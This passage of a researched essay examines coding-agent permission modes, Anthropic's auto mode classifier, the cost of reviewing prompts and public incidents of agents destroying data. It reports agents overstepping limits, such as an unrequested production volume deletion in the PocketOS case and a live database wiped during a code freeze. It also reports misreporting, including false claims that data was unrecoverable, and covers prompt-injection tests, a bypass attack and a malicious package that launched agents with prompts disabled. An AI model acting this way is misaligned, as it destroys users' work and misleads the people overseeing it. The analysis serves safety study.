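| Missed an artificial attempt to leak data (1,000 cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cut wrongful blocks to about a twentieth but let through more than twice as many overreaching actions. Anthropic gave up some safety for convenience, as NASA did when it weighed risk against cost and schedule. The trade may still have been sensible, because a filter that blocked one in twelve ordinary actions would probably have driven many users back to bypass mode.

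The 17 percent figure is imprecise because it rests on about nine misses in 52 cases, which is compatible with a true rate from about 9 to 30 percent. The cases also came from sessions where an Anthropic employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample excludes any overreach that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

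Anthropic improved the classifier before making auto mode the default, so its current error rates may be lower. Apollo Research, a UK AI safety company, tested the classifier with artificial attacks, and the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic made changes. Anthropic had never seen some of those attacks, which makes the improvement more credible.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against Codex with automatic review. This is weak evidence that auto mode itself prevents attacks, because only 0.09 percent succeeded against the same generation of Anthropic's models in bypass mode, which left auto mode almost nothing to stop. The attacks had also been tuned against an older Anthropic model. Anthropic commissioned this test and worked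 with Apollo on the other.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, outside researchers Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code harder, deliberately ambiguous tasks, and auto mode missed 81 percent of the actions it should have stopped. That is much worse than Anthropic's result, but the researchers attribute the gap to the type of task and do not dispute Anthropic's figures.

### The comparison of flagged sessions

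Anthropic also studied harm in real use, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. All came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model scored each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 out of 10 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Harm that scored 7 or higher and that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

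These percentages do not describe ordinary use. A safety system flags sessions because something about them looks suspicious, so serious harm is presumably much more common among flagged sessions than among all sessions. The selection could also distort the comparison between the two modes. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions and caused serious harm equally often:

| Imaginary example | Manual approval | Auto mode |
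| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful sessions, all flagged | 20 | 20 |
| Harmless sessions flagged by mistake | 300 | 800 |
| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

In the example, neither mode is safer, yet the percentages match Anthropic's. This could happen if auto mode sessions contain more unsupervised actions and therefore trigger more false alarms. The bias could also go the other way and hide part of auto mode's advantage. Anthropic could settle this by reporting the number of flagged sessions and total sessions in each mode.

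The users were not comparable either. Auto mode was still optional in May and June, so the people using it had chosen it, and they may have had more experience or safer projects. On the other hand, auto mode suits long tasks, which give an agent more chances to do damage, so its lower rate is encouraging. Still, the comparison is much weaker evidence than an experiment that randomly assigned users to a mode.

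### A lower standard or a better check?

The new default resembles what NASA did with O-ring damage. Letting an agent run commands that no person had approved used to be outside Claude Code's standard settings. Many users did it anyway, and Anthropic cited their behavior as a reason to make a version of it the default. The company also had commercial reasons, since it reports that auto mode users on its business plans complete about 25 percent more pull requests.

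Anthropic tested whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts", and in its experiment with paid testers such users caught few dangerous commands. This baseline strengthens the comparison with NASA, whose reviewers also took damage they had already accepted as their baseline. A stricter baseline would be a developer who reads every prompt. In March, Anthropic admitted that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for such a developer and said it was meant mainly for people who would otherwise use bypass mode. By August it was the default for both kinds of user.

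But Anthropic replaced the old check, whereas NASA kept flying with the same joints. Auto mode suspends the broadest allow rules, so a developer who has such a rule gets more protection in auto mode than in Manual mode, where the commands the rule allows run without review.

Testing alone does not settle which comparison is fairer, because NASA had tests too. Its engineers' mistake was finding reasons to continue when the damage exceeded their limit. When tests have revealed failures, Anthropic has so far mostly made the classifier stricter. Dropping the advice to use isolation looks more like what NASA did, although the classifier had improved in the meantime.

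The change is probably an improvement for developers who had stopped reading prompts or worked in bypass mode. The NASA comparison fits better for careful developers who had never changed the setting, because Anthropic replaced their review with one it had described as possibly worse. They can switch back, but first they have to notice the change and decide the extra work is worth it. Figures on how many have switched back would show how strongly the default shapes practice, but none seem to be public.

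The default will probably affect newcomers most. People who chose bypass mode in 2025 knew they were departing from the recommended practice, but someone who starts using Claude Code today lets a model approve commands without having decided to, and may never learn to judge a shell command. The setting is a recommendation, and research on defaults suggests that many newcomers will take it as one.

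Willison came to accept part of Anthropic's case during 2026. In March, he wrote in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) that he was unconvinced by protections that rely on AI, because they do not behave the same way every time. He wanted a sandbox by default instead, with fixed limits on files and network connections. In August, he agreed that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but wanted more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection. He doubted that any version of auto mode could stop an agent from installing a malicious package that looked like a normal part of the job.

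Nineteen days later, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) relayed Rehberger's report of an attack that got past auto mode in about 80 percent of attempts. Willison again urged developers to run their agents in a sandbox.

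## Is giving up approval a mistake?

Reading permission prompts takes time, and most of the commands that trigger them are harmless. A developer who stops reading them may have better uses for the time. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, made the general case for this kind of choice before coding agents existed.

### Herley's argument

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that people behave rationally when they ignore security advice about passwords, fake websites and browser warnings. The usual explanation had been that they were lazy or ignorant. Herley's reasoning was that following the advice would burden people more than it would benefit them, because everyone has to take a precaution every day, but it helps only the few who would otherwise have become victims.

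On this view, advice is worth following only if the burden of following it is less than Δ*p* × *H*, where Δ*p* is how much the advice lowers a user's yearly chance of becoming a victim and *H* is the harm a victim suffers. Suppose an attack hits 1 percent of users a year and takes 10 hours of each victim's time. The average user then loses six minutes a year, or about one second a day. A precaution that takes longer than that each day takes more time than it saves, even if it works perfectly.

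Some common advice failed this test badly. Herley estimated that 0.37 percent of users fell for fake websites each year. If each victim lost 10 hours, the average loss was 2.2 minutes per user per year, but checking web addresses for one minute a day would take each user 365 minutes a year. Herley also knew of no one whom a browser's identity warning had saved from harm.

The argument is about averages, so a user with much more to lose than most could still benefit from the advice. Herley also added a note that the paper should not encourage anyone to ignore security policies.

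### A year of permission prompts

A developer who answers 100 prompts a day, at five seconds each, would spend about 35 hours on them over 250 working days. The number of prompts is plausible, since Anthropic writes of "dozens or hundreds" of such decisions a day, but the five seconds is an assumption.

Suppose also that the agent proposes one dangerous command a year, and that the developer catches 13.6 percent of such commands, as Anthropic's paid testers did. Let *C* be the hours spent reviewing each year, *n* the number of dangerous commands a year, *r* the share caught and *L* the average hours lost when a dangerous command gets through. Reviewing saves more time than it takes when *r* × *n* × *L* is greater than *C*. With these numbers, *L* must exceed about 255 hours, which is more than six weeks of full-time work.

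The answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Hours of review a year | Loss above which review pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 35 | 255 hours |
| Catches 5%, like testers late in long sessions | 35 | 694 hours |
| Catches 50% in the same five seconds | 35 | 69 hours |
| Catches 50% but takes 20 seconds per prompt | 139 | 278 hours |
| Catches 13.6%, and each interruption costs 30 seconds in all | 208 | 1,532 hours |
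| Sees only 10 prompts a day, takes 20 seconds and catches 50% | 14 | 28 hours |

Having fewer prompts helps a great deal, while reading each one more carefully doesn't help much if it takes proportionally longer. This is a good argument for narrow allow rules. A developer who keeps all the prompts but approves them unread is still interrupted and gets almost no protection.

There is also a limit to how many dangerous commands anyone can catch. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that runs an ordinary build command on a project containing a malicious library, which then reads the developer's login key. Because the approval prompt shows only the build command, even a careful reader would probably approve it.

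### Backups and production logins

The loss from one bad command depends mostly on what the agent can reach and whether the developer can undo the damage. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Among the cases where they could tell how recovery went, 31 percent were easy to repair, 29 percent took substantial effort and 40 percent involved permanent loss. People are probably more likely to report a permanent loss than one they quickly repaired, so the share of all accidents that end in permanent loss is likely lower than 40 percent.

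If good backups reduce the loss to two hours, reviewing prompts takes the developer 35 hours a year and saves about 16 minutes. Giving up approval is then clearly reasonable, at least for accidents that a backup can repair, which don't include a leaked password.

Now suppose the agent has a login to a live customer database, and one bad command would set the developer back 2,000 hours of work. A developer who catches only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands would still save 272 hours a year on average, nearly eight times the hours spent reviewing. This developer should read the prompts or, better still, take the login away from the agent.

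A developer who stops reviewing every prompt can still use a sandbox. If the sandbox took 20 hours a year to maintain and prevented 80 percent of the damage, it would save more time than it took once the loss exceeded 25 hours a year, about a tenth of the threshold for reviewing prompts. These numbers are invented too, but Herley's argument is strongest against precautions that demand attention all day, and it doesn't justify giving up approval without putting another safeguard in its place.

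*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) provides a simple model of how much to review. Let *c* be the cost of reviewing one action, *h* the expected harm from an unreviewed one, and *β* a measure of how quickly errors compound. When *h* is less than *c*, the best share of actions to leave unreviewed is (*c* − *h*) / (2*βh*), as long as this is at most 1. In the paper's example, where the harm is a third of the review cost, that share is 78 percent. The model is only conceptual, and a reviewer who misses most dangerous commands would gain less from reviewing. Still, it shows why reviewing only some actions may be best.

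Actions that cannot be undone are the obvious ones to review. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of the actions its models took through outside developers' software appeared irreversible. If the same share applied to the 25,000 prompts in the example, a developer would need to review about 200 a year, which would take a little over three hours at one minute each. But as the build command shows, neither a person nor a simple filter can always identify irreversible actions in advance.

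### Do people make this calculation well?

Herley showed that ignoring advice can be rational, but not that the people who ignore it have weighed the pros and cons. Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018) tested whether people do this in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, using a simulated bank account that held up to $5 of real money. They told participants the exact chance that a simulated hack would empty the account. Participants could reduce the risk by turning on two-factor authentication, which meant entering a code from their phone at every login.

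Of the 125 people who finished the first round, 48 percent made the choice that paid best, given the value of their time. In the second round, 58 percent did. In the first round, about two-thirds of participants facing the lowest risk turned on protection that was not worth their time, and over a third of those facing the highest risk turned down protection that would have been worth it.

People also tended to repeat their first choice, even though the researchers had randomly assigned them a new level of risk for the second round. Similarly, a developer who turns on bypass mode for a weekend project could easily leave it on when the agent later gets access to something valuable. Developers also have a harder choice than these participants did, because nobody tells them the odds.

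Redmiles and colleagues also compared policies in a thought experiment about online workers. Requiring two-factor authentication from everyone cost $275 per 1,000 workers and saved $148. Requiring it only from workers for whom the savings exceeded the cost reduced the total cost to $32 and still saved $128. The researchers chose the hacking rates arbitrarily, but the comparison supports asking for more care from developers with production logins than from those with throwaway projects.

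### The missing hazard rate

The break-even point depends heavily on the assumption of one dangerous command a year. With ten a year, reviewing would be worthwhile if each one caused a loss of more than about 26 hours. With one every ten years, the loss would have to exceed about 2,550 hours. No one has measured the real rate well enough to choose between these figures.

Public reports show that harm occurs. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) collected 199 incidents involving AI agents, 67 of them with coding agents. The collection cannot show how often harm occurs because nobody knows how many sessions passed without incident.

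Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closer in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* because they started from sessions instead of accidents. In logs of 20,574 coding sessions, they found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what an agent had done. About 90.5 percent of these took extra effort and reduced trust but did no irreversible damage. That is fairly reassuring, but the other 9.5 percent is not a rate of disasters. An AI model graded the severity of the damage and matched the human experts' grade in only 64 percent of a test sample. The count also leaves out any harm that the developer didn't notice or didn't mention to the agent, such as a silently copied password.

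Developers can't easily work out the rate of dangerous commands from their own experience either. For a developer who runs five sessions each working day, one dangerous command a year is one in 1,250 sessions. Even 750 sessions without a dangerous command wouldn't rule out a rate that low.

Herley faced the same lack of data about passwords and doubted the experts because they couldn't show that their advice was worth the effort. That doubt is fair, but developers who give up approval can't show that they are safe either.

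### Harm to other people

The "externalities" in Herley's title are mostly the time users spend protecting themselves, not the harm they cause others by failing to do so. Banks generally refunded stolen money, which gave users even less reason to be careful but left the banks with the loss.

Coding agents can do much more damage to others. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues examined, 42 percent of the harm reached files outside the agent's project, including system files and secrets. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* includes a case in which coding agents posted internal screenshots to public repositories under employees' accounts. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 52 percent of respondents worked with proprietary or confidential code, 49 percent with sensitive data and 38 percent on production systems.

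Suppose one bad command would waste 20 hours of the developer's time and 2,000 hours of other people's. Reviewing prompts takes the developer 35 hours a year and saves them less than three, so stopping is rational for the developer. But reviewing saves about 275 hours a year when everyone's losses are counted, so stopping leaves people as a whole much worse off.

Employers can correct for this because they pay for both the time spent on review and much of the damage. An independent developer who maintains a popular code package has no employer to do this. If an agent publishes a harmful version, the people who installed the package bear most of the loss, and they had no say in how the developer used the agent.

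### One attack, many victims

A single attack can hit many developers at once. According to Zhong and colleagues, attackers have recently targeted coding agents through compromised libraries, and thousands of agents could download the same library on the same day.

This does not change the average loss in Herley's calculation, but it makes that average much harder to learn. Imagine 100,000 developers who each have a 10 percent chance per year of losing 100 hours. If the losses are independent, about 10,000 developers suffer one every year, and other developers hear about it. If instead there is a 10 percent chance each year that one attack hits all 100,000, the average loss is still 10 hours per developer per year. But there is a 59 percent chance that five years will pass without any victims, and developers could easily conclude that the risk is close to zero.

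A single attack that hits many developers may also do more damage than separate attacks on the same number of developers. Attackers could use the stolen logins to publish infected versions of the victims' packages, which would reach other developers. Herley's calculation works well for fake websites, where many small losses each year give a fairly stable rate. For a rare attack on many developers at once, a period without losses is much weaker evidence that the risk is low.

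### Does monitoring replace approval?

Anthropic found that experienced users interrupt their agents more often, and it argues that good oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters", not approving every action. If these users watch the agent instead of answering prompts, they are still supervising it, but in a different way.

Salerno and colleagues found that developers supervise agents by setting limits in advance, watching them work, or reviewing the results afterwards, depending on the risk, their trust in the agent and how much time they have. Most turns are also short enough to watch. In early 2026, Anthropic put the median turn in Claude Code at about 45 seconds, although one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes.

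In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57 percent of developers said they watched their agent's output and intervened when needed. They mostly intervened to correct the work:

| Reason for intervening | Share of respondents |
| --- | --- |
| The agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction | 65% |
| It chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach | 54% |
| It changed more than requested | 51% |
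| It was about to change files it should not touch | 35% |
| It was about to run a risky or destructive command | 34% |

The lower figures for dangerous actions don't prove neglect, since some developers may never have seen their agent attempt one. But monitoring works better for catching a bad approach, which develops over minutes, than a deletion or a leak, which can be over before anyone reacts.

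The agent's own account of its work is also unreliable. Among the reports Zhong and colleagues collected in which the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68 percent and made false claims about what had happened in another 11 percent. A developer who only reads the agent's messages could therefore miss the damage. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that a person approving an agent's actions has to keep track of its goals, plan, current state and past actions, and that present interfaces do little to support this. Someone who monitors the agent needs the same information.

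Wu and colleagues found that developers who granted more autonomy did not report more safeguards, which also counts against the idea that they compensate in other ways. This evidence is inconclusive because the questionnaire covered monitoring separately from risk management. Developers who grant more autonomy might still watch their agents more closely, and the researchers suggest this as a possible explanation for why some approve requests without reading them. However, only 20 percent of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did, so most had no systematic way to find out about an action they had missed.

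Monitoring probably does replace approval for catching poor work. There is little evidence that it does so for stopping dangerous actions.

### When is it deviance?

Whether giving up approval is a mistake depends on the expected loss, not on whether it counts as deviance. NASA's engineers followed their rules and were badly mistaken, while a developer can break a tool maker's rule at almost no risk. Giving up approval is best described as deviance when it breaks a standard that someone actually holds, the developer has stopped seeing it as a violation, and other people would bear much of the loss.

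| Practice | Standard broken | Does the developer know? | Who bears the loss? | Does "deviance" fit? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bypass mode in an isolated container | None | Not applicable | Mostly the developer | No |
| Bypass mode on a personal laptop with backups | The tool maker's | Usually, since a warning appears | Mostly the developer | Weakly |
| Approving production commands unread when the employer requires review | The employer's | Perhaps not any more | The employer and its customers | Strongly |
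| Bypass mode on a laptop with a login for publishing a popular package | The tool maker's | At first, then perhaps less | The package's users | Strongly |
| Leaving auto mode on for major production changes | The tool maker's | Often not | The employer and its customers | Partly |

The last case arises because Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. A newcomer who has never heard this advice is uninformed and hasn't gradually come to accept a violation. The term "normalization of deviance" much better fits an experienced developer who used to review such changes and stopped because nothing went wrong.

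Whether a developer knows the practice is risky matters because Vaughan's engineers did not think they were breaking any standard. A developer who calls bypass mode reckless and uses it anyway is knowingly gambling, which is closer to Feynman's Russian roulette than to Vaughan's account. Normalization happens when someone who once knew the practice was risky no longer thinks about the risk.

How much the label matters depends on who bears the loss. Developers who risk only their own files may reasonably prefer speed, and others have little reason to object. When customers or users of a package would be harmed by a mistake, the developer's tolerance for risk is not enough to justify giving up approval.

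Independent developers may have no employer's rules to break, but many have standards of their own. Someone who still believes they should read every command but has not done so for months is breaking a standard that nobody else can see or enforce.

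## What has gone wrong so far, and how did other developers react?

Since July 2025, several developers and very small firms have publicly described how a coding agent destroyed their data. Most of these accounts rest on one person's word, and few mention whether the agent needed approval before acting. Many also quote the agent's explanation, which is weak evidence because a language model will produce a plausible reason for a deletion whether or not it is true.

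### Replit, July 2025

Replit is an online service where people build and host software by chatting with an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people in the business software industry, used it for over 100 hours to build an app. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* reports that the agent then deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

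The agent could reach that data because Replit apps used one database for both testing and live use, which Lemkin had not realized. He had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing should change, and repeated it eleven times in capital letters. He had also told the agent to show him all proposed changes first, according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025). This instruction amounted to a permission prompt, but it existed only as text in the chat, and no setting enforced it.

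The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He tried anyway and got it back. In Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025), he said he would have challenged the agent's claim if he had known what he had since learned.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed Lemkin's report that the agent had deleted live data and called the deletion unacceptable. Within 72 hours, he announced separate databases for testing and live use, easier recovery, and a planning mode in which the agent could not change anything. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that they would enforce a code freeze.

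The public argued about whose fault it was. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide explained how to undo changes, and suggested that Lemkin had not read it. It also said "production" was a grand word for a quickly built pet project. Lemkin blamed the tool. According to NDTV, he wrote on the day of the deletion that he would never trust Replit again, though he was soon building more apps with it.

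### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS is a small company whose software runs bookings for car rental firms. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, describes an agent working on a routine task in a test environment. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor. When it ran into a login that didn't match, it tried, without being asked, to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for a token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. A single request with that token deleted the volume, which held the live database, in nine seconds.

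Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data. Deleting the volume also deleted its backups, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. The next morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping them reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

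In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms the main facts but disputes Crane's claim that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. He says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway didn't make it obvious which kind to pick. Railway kept separate disaster backups off site, and by 27 April it had recovered the data.

Before the incident, Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made on its website, but deletions requested by a program took effect immediately. The company then extended the 48-hour window to those requests and began delaying the deletion of backups too. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) attributes the change directly to the incident. When Tom's Hardware published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, it had seen no comparable statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

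Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab says whether Cursor was set to ask before running commands. Crane relied on written rules, including one against destructive actions. The agent afterwards listed the rules it had broken, and Crane treats this list as a confession. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* and Futurism's *Claude AI deletes company database* both warned readers that parts of the story came from the chatbot.

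Commenters on Hacker News disagreed about who was to blame. Many blamed Crane for running an agent without understanding the hosting service, and several were annoyed that Crane blamed two vendors in the post and admitted no mistake. Others defended Crane, arguing that Cursor advertised protection against destructive commands and that customers have to trust vendors at some point. A third group blamed Railway for issuing such a powerful token without a warning. One commenter noted that a person could easily have made the same mistake, because the test and live environments shared a volume.

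Crane also called for new defaults, such as a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself. Commenters doubted that an ordinary confirmation would help, since an agent trying to delete something would probably answer yes. They preferred tokens with fewer permissions and a delay before any deletion becomes final. Railway's 48-hour window is such a delay, and it works even if nobody is watching when the deletion happens.

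Some of the advice elsewhere was less convincing. Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'* recommended narrowly scoped tokens and offline backups, which would have helped, but it also recommended manually confirming every terminal command. Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so a developer who relies only on manual confirmation may gain little.

### Three deletions on developers' own computers

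The other deletions hit files on the developer's own machine, where no hosting company could restore them.

In December 2025 a Mac user asked Claude Code to clean up an old project. According to the Reddit post *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, the agent ran a delete command that named three project folders and then "~/", which means the user's entire home folder, including documents, downloads and saved passwords. The post is the only evidence. In the Hacker News thread *Claude CLI deleted my home directory and wiped my Mac*, posted by tamnd, a commenter blamed bypass mode, which "does exactly what it says", and advised using it only in a sandbox with no important data.

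In August 2026 the developer Sebastien Guillemot lost 700 GB of files, including a week's work. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, he wanted a script to give each agent its own temporary folder and empty it afterwards. Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest public model line, proposed a check to avoid deleting files still in use, but Guillemot found the code too complicated. The agent then had a second copy of itself review the script for safety. Anthropic's software flagged the work as risky and switched to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which deleted the files while testing the script.

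The switch may have contributed to the loss, as the article suggests, but nobody can tell from one case whether the newer model would have avoided it. The incident is hard to blame on a careless user, because Guillemot was working on a safeguard and the deletion happened during a safety test.

In September 2026 a developer on Windows asked Claude Code to update a mirror (a second copy) of a project. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the developer's reconstruction of what happened. The existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy. That copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point elsewhere on the disk. The agent's script followed them into the live project and emptied it.

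The script deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds. Only 7,332 belonged to the old copy, and the developer believes the other 48,218 were live. The script also damaged the project's stored history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. The agent reported that it had broken something, but by then the script had finished.

Nobody has independently confirmed the loss, and the developer later deleted the Reddit post, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. Antipov's report does not mention which permission mode was on or any response from Anthropic.

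Reddit users had little sympathy. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) sums up their view as a "classic case of FAFO", slang for getting what you deserve after being reckless. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that they mostly criticized the lack of a remote backup. This criticism is fair because a current copy on another machine would have saved nearly everything. A sandbox could also have helped, but Claude Code's built-in one doesn't work on Windows unless the user also installs a Linux system inside Windows.

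### An infected package

In August 2025, attackers published infected versions of Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript projects. When a developer installed one, a hidden script collected passwords and access keys from the machine. If the script found an AI agent such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI, it also started the agent with permission prompts turned off and instructions to look for files likely to contain secrets. The script then posted the stolen data in public repositories under the victims' GitHub accounts.

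The developers' own permission settings did not protect them here, because the attackers' script chose the settings. Even a developer who read every permission prompt could have been a victim. A sandbox around the agent would not have helped if the developer installed the package outside it.

The Nx maintainers withdrew the infected versions and tightened their publishing process. Most of the advice that followed was about replacing stolen keys and blocking scripts that run during installation. Developers had less reason to blame one another than after a deletion, because the victims had only installed a tool that they and many others already trusted.

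### Would reading the prompt have helped?

If these losses happened because developers approved commands without reading them, a developer who read each command should have been able to prevent them. The table below gives estimates of whether a careful reader would have noticed the danger if the agent had asked for approval.

| Incident | What the agent or script could reach | Recovery | Would a careful reader have noticed? |
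| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infected Nx package | Keys and files on the machine | Victims had to replace stolen keys | No, because the script turned the prompts off |
| Replit | The live database | Restored | Probably |
| Mac home folder | The user's whole home folder | None known | Perhaps, but the danger was two characters long |
| PocketOS | The company's whole account with its host | Restored by the host | Yes, because the request named the deletion |
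| Guillemot's files | The home folder | A week's work lost | Hard to tell |
| 48,000 files | The live project, through junctions | No current copy | Probably not, because the fault was inside a script |

The PocketOS incident is the clearest case for permission prompts, because the agent's request contained the word "volumeDelete" when nobody had asked it to delete anything. The September script, by contrast, was meant to delete files, so a developer asked to approve it would have had to work out how it treated junctions to notice the danger.

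Limiting what the agent could reach, or keeping a separate copy, would have helped in more of these cases than reading prompts carefully. Some of the incidents could have happened even if the developer had read every prompt.

### "The user should have known better"

Commenters blamed the victim after almost every deletion. This could help the risky habit persist, because readers who spot a mistake they would never make can decide the story doesn't apply to them and go on as before. On the FreeBSD Forums, a developer who could hardly believe the PocketOS story described working with a sandboxed agent, three remote backups and three local copies.

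Each loss had its own specific cause. Lemkin's test and live data shared a database, Crane's token gave too much access, and the September project contained junctions. NASA's engineers likewise blamed the O-ring damage of April 1985 on a weak leak test and kept flying. Such an explanation can be correct and still mislead, because the next failure will probably have a different cause.

A vendor's repair can have the same effect. Abdelwahab wrote that after Railway's change "this issue can’t happen moving forward". The change does prevent an instant, permanent deletion through the same request, but an agent that finds a powerful token on a laptop can still do plenty of other damage with it.

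But some developers are exceptions. The one with six copies would have lost very little in the September incident, so carrying on unchanged was a sound decision. Blame can also support a stricter norm. Several Hacker News commenters insisted that nobody should give a language model access to anything they can't risk losing, which is stricter than most tool makers' defaults.

The lesson other developers take from an incident depends on which mistake people blame. If they tell the victim to keep backups, a developer who already has backups can go on approving commands unread, and will usually avoid a permanent loss but still be exposed to leaked passwords. Criticism of the access the agent had applies to far more people. Reactions to the September deletion were mainly about backups, while the PocketOS discussion covered both backups and access.

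The access argument was sometimes inaccurate, though. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code, now with agentic AI* attributes the PocketOS loss partly to a decision to let an agent into the live system. According to Crane, nobody made that decision; the agent was working in the test environment and found a token that someone had left in a file. Readers may have given an agent live access in the same way without knowing it.

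It is also unclear how many critics were better protected than the people they criticized. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* called the PocketOS arrangement "a pretty typical setup" until things went wrong. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who gave agents more autonomy did not report more safeguards. If the critics resemble those respondents, many of them shared the risk that they attributed to other people's stupidity.

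Blaming the victim probably does help the habit persist among developers who lack the safeguards they recommend, but nobody has measured how many such developers there are. Commenters on these threads are also a small and opinionated part of the audience, and the threads would not show readers who made a backup without commenting.

### What the catalogues contain

Several organizations collect incidents more systematically. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, maintains *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which held 44 cases as of June 2026. METR includes a case only if the agent deliberately acted against the user's clear intention. It scores each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task.

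| Where METR found the cases | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Its own tests of AI models | 18 |
| Anthropic's published reports on its models | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared them anonymously | 2 |

An AI agent searched public documents for cases, and METR included every incident that the documents described in enough detail. METR's own tests had produced over 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, and it kept only the ones it found most interesting after a quick review. It left out tests designed to provoke bad behavior. An AI model helped score the severity of each case.

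Under these rules, the catalogue is nearly useless for estimating how often individual developers lose data. All 24 public cases came from Anthropic and OpenAI, so it almost certainly contains none of the losses described above. The September deletion would not qualify anyway, because the agent apparently did not realize that it was emptying the live project. Anthropic's large share reflects the detailed reports it publishes and is not evidence that its models misbehave more than others.

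The catalogue is more informative about what agents will do deliberately. In 25 of the 44 cases the agent both overreached and deceived, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44. Judging by Wu and colleagues' survey, few individual developers do any such monitoring.

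The AI Incident Database, a public collection that groups published reports by incident, covers two of the losses. Its *SaaStr* page links five reports to the Replit deletion, and its page on the Railway API links three to PocketOS. This grouping is useful because someone counting news stories would count eight incidents instead of two. But the database can't include incidents that nobody writes about, so losses at businesses with a public profile are more likely to appear than those of hobbyists.

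*Replication of Agentic Security Events* and Zhong and colleagues present larger collections, but these also start from publicly reported harm.

### Losses that stay on forums

Many losses get no press coverage. In March 2026, a developer in Australia reported on OpenAI's forum that months of professional work had vanished from a Windows computer while Codex was running (OpenAI Developer Community, 2026). Unusually, the post names the permission setting, "Full Access". The developer noticed the loss only when the project looked empty.

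Others in the OpenAI Developer Community thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* described similar losses. One had asked Codex to delete unneeded files from a project and lost about 700 GB from the rest of the drive. Another lost about 240 GB after asking it to move some source code to a different drive. In the Google AI Developers Forum thread *CRITICAL BUG*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity reported losing decades of personal files and blamed a default setting that let commands run automatically. These are all unconfirmed personal accounts.

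Guillemot's loss and the one reported on OpenAI's forum were the same size, but only Guillemot's got its own story at Tom's Hardware. The irony that the agent was testing a safeguard may explain the difference. The PocketOS story included a nine-second deletion and a written "confession", and Notebookcheck's *AI coding agent rips through startup's entire production database in 9 seconds* notes that it went viral on X. A developer who loses an afternoon's work has no comparable details to report.

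Some people also have good reason to keep quiet. A freelancer might lose clients by admitting to a deletion, and people who have read the comments under these posts may expect strangers to criticize them too. Others never find out that anything happened. Stealing a password doesn't remove any files, so thefts are harder to notice and probably even more underreported than deletions.

Details change as a striking story spreads. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) describes the PocketOS agent finding a key for Amazon's cloud service, deleting the database and then looking for the backups. According to Crane, the token was for Railway, and the request that deleted the database also deleted the backups. The article mainly presents the views of an executive whose company sells protection for such keys, and the altered version happens to make a better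 case for that product. Someone who built a catalogue of incidents from retellings could easily record the wrong cause.

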